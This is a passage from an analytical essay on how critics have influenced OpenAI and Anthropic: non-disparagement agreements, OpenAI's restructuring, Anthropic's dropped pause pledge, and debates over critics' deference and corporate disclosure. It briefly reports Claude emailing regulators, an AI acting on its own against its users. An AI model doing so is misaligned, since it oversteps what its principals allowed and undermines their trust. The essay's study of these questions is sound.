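Individual disputes at frontier developers have no control group, but they leave a record of what the company intended and when it changed its plans. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused anyway, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth.

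Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anybody's earned shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. He said the company had spent about a month correcting its exit documents, and that former employees who were worried could contact him. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back earned shares. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares and released them from their promise not to criticise it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

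If Altman's account is accurate, OpenAI might have changed the paperwork for employees who left later even without press coverage. Its release of people who had already signed is harder to explain without that coverage, because the company had benefited from their silence and had shown no sign of wanting to give it up. Altman at first offered to deal with worried individuals one at a time, and the general release came only after the second article.

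Piper had no power over OpenAI, but she had documents that it couldn't deny, and its current employees were reading them. Many of those employees held shares under the same terms. OpenAI needed them to stay, and it could reassure them without giving up much, since it said it had never used the clause. Critics will find it harder to win a change that requires a company to give up a product or billions of dollars of investment.

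### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a business under the nonprofit's control, with a limit on how much investors could earn. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit would receive shares and run charitable programmes, but would no longer control the business.

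Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI over its direction. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees, law professors and Geoffrey Hinton wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to stop a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of the company. A coalition of Californian charities had objected on similar grounds. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring in October, after both attorneys general had negotiated conditions.

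| | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form of the business | Public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation |
| Limit on investors' returns | Removed | Removed |
| Nonprofit's power | Shareholder without control | Appoints and can remove the business's directors |
| Nonprofit's stake | To be set by independent valuers | About 26 per cent, with a right to more if the company's value rises enough |
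| Safety decisions | No special rule announced | Directors must put the mission before shareholders' returns, and a nonprofit committee can halt a release |

OpenAI got the legal form it wanted and can now offer investors unlimited returns, so critics who thought a charity's assets should never enrich investors lost the main argument. But the nonprofit kept the formal control that OpenAI had planned to take away, and the company accepted new safety rules. The committee in the last row will receive Transluce's full report on OpenAI's internal models.

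This is a strong case of outside influence, because OpenAI had published the plan it later abandoned and had money at stake. SoftBank, a large investor, could reduce its investment if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of 2025. OpenAI said it changed the plan after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

It is less clear how much the critics changed what the attorneys general did. Both had legal authority over charitable assets, and Delaware's had started reviewing the plan before the April letter. Critics gave the officials legal arguments, testimony from former employees and a public reason to be strict, but without the officials, OpenAI could have ignored the letter.

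The concession's practical value is also uncertain. When the new structure took effect, the nonprofit and the business had almost the same board members, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be supervising themselves. The safety committee's chair was an exception. A better test will be whether the committee ever stops a release that managers want.

### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

Critics had no comparable authority to back them when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it no longer required a pause if Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

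Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anybody if competitors carried on. The company also argued that dangerous capabilities had proved hard to measure against fixed thresholds, and that governments had not required everyone to take the same precautions. Another reason was Karnofsky's complaint that the old policy pressured staff to declare models safe.

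These reasons deserve some weight, because the public may be no safer if a careful company stops while careless ones continue. But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise, and a pledge to pause matters most when pausing is expensive. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he understood the change but worried that danger could now increase gradually, without any one moment setting off an alarm.

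The criticism did not bring the pledge back. In July the AI Safety Index still listed Anthropic among the companies that had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic did promise regular risk reports and some outside review, which later allowed METR to criticise how the company described its acceleration. But Anthropic introduced those measures together with the weaker pledge, so they weren't a concession to people who objected to it. The six-week training delay that Amodei announced in November didn't restore the old rule either, because the company could have chosen not to delay.

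Anthropic could withstand the criticism because nobody could force it to keep a voluntary promise. SB 53 was no obstacle because Anthropic had written a separate framework to comply with it. Customers and employees who might have left in protest also had few rivals with stricter promises to turn to.

Anthropic kept the pledge for more than two years, perhaps partly because it feared criticism for dropping it. This kind of influence leaves little evidence, because people rarely report on promises that a company considered breaking but kept.

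### Have critics been too deferential?

Some people think critics could have achieved more by speaking up sooner. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, accuses people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) of an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people". It argues that they gave Altman, and to a lesser extent Amodei, the benefit of the doubt for years, and that this let safety become an excuse for building more powerful models.

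The essay's clearest example is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that taught a model to search the internet. A senior researcher presented it as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several people who cared about safety joined. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose release drew many billions of dollars into AI. A critic could have asked at the time whether the project would do more for safety or for OpenAI's products.

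The writer also admits to having downvoted, years earlier, a post about criticising AI companies, apparently out of fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. This is one person's recollection, but people rarely invent stories that make them look timid. The essay adds that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher then at OpenAI, seems to have opposed within the company the enlarging of its language models, but that no public criticism from his time there can be found. OpenAI enlarged the models anyway.

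Critics outside OpenAI also seem to have been deferential. METR has admitted leaving some unflattering claims out of its Frontier Risk Report, partly to preserve its relations with the companies, and both it and Redwood Research considered their future access when writing about the Hugging Face attack. These admissions show that critics held back, but not that companies would have behaved differently if they hadn't. Christiano has argued that the training method he helped develop mattered little to ChatGPT's success, though the essay disputes this, and other companies were building language models at the same time. Public criticism might have slowed OpenAI, or it might only have led to the critics losing their jobs.

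### Does hostile criticism reduce disclosure?

Some people make the opposite complaint, that critics are so harsh that companies learn to tell them less. Companies do have this incentive, because a developer that publishes an alarming test result may face a week of angry headlines it would have avoided by never running the test. Anthropic's unusual openness was part of why it took the blame when people misread its account of Claude emailing regulators.

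Disclosure seems to have worsened in some respects. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell in 2025, though the questions had also changed. Brundage and colleagues report that, by some analyses, the quality of companies' public reporting on outside audits has declined. Neither source blames hostile critics. Competition gives companies another reason to hide their methods, and lawyers may advise them to publish less when regulators or private plaintiffs could use the documents in court.

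Other evidence suggests that criticism can make companies more open. After Gender Shades named them, IBM and Microsoft released new versions, discussed the study and published more about how they handled bias, although IBM's figures were flattering. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that being scored can improve companies' incentives, citing the results of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. That view comes from the people who run the index, and those three companies sell mainly to businesses, which may reward openness more than the public does.

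Companies also keep quiet about problems nobody has attacked them for. *Whose Risks Count?* finds that companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents it studied. When Meta added AI agents to the risks it describes to investors, it didn't mention that agents had already caused an incident. If companies disclose so little by default, gentler criticism might not persuade them to disclose much more.

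To test the complaint properly, researchers would have to record what several companies disclosed before and after a hostile campaign against only some of them. They would also have to separate the effect of hostility from the effect of accuracy, since a company may be just as unhappy about a polite report that finds a serious fault.
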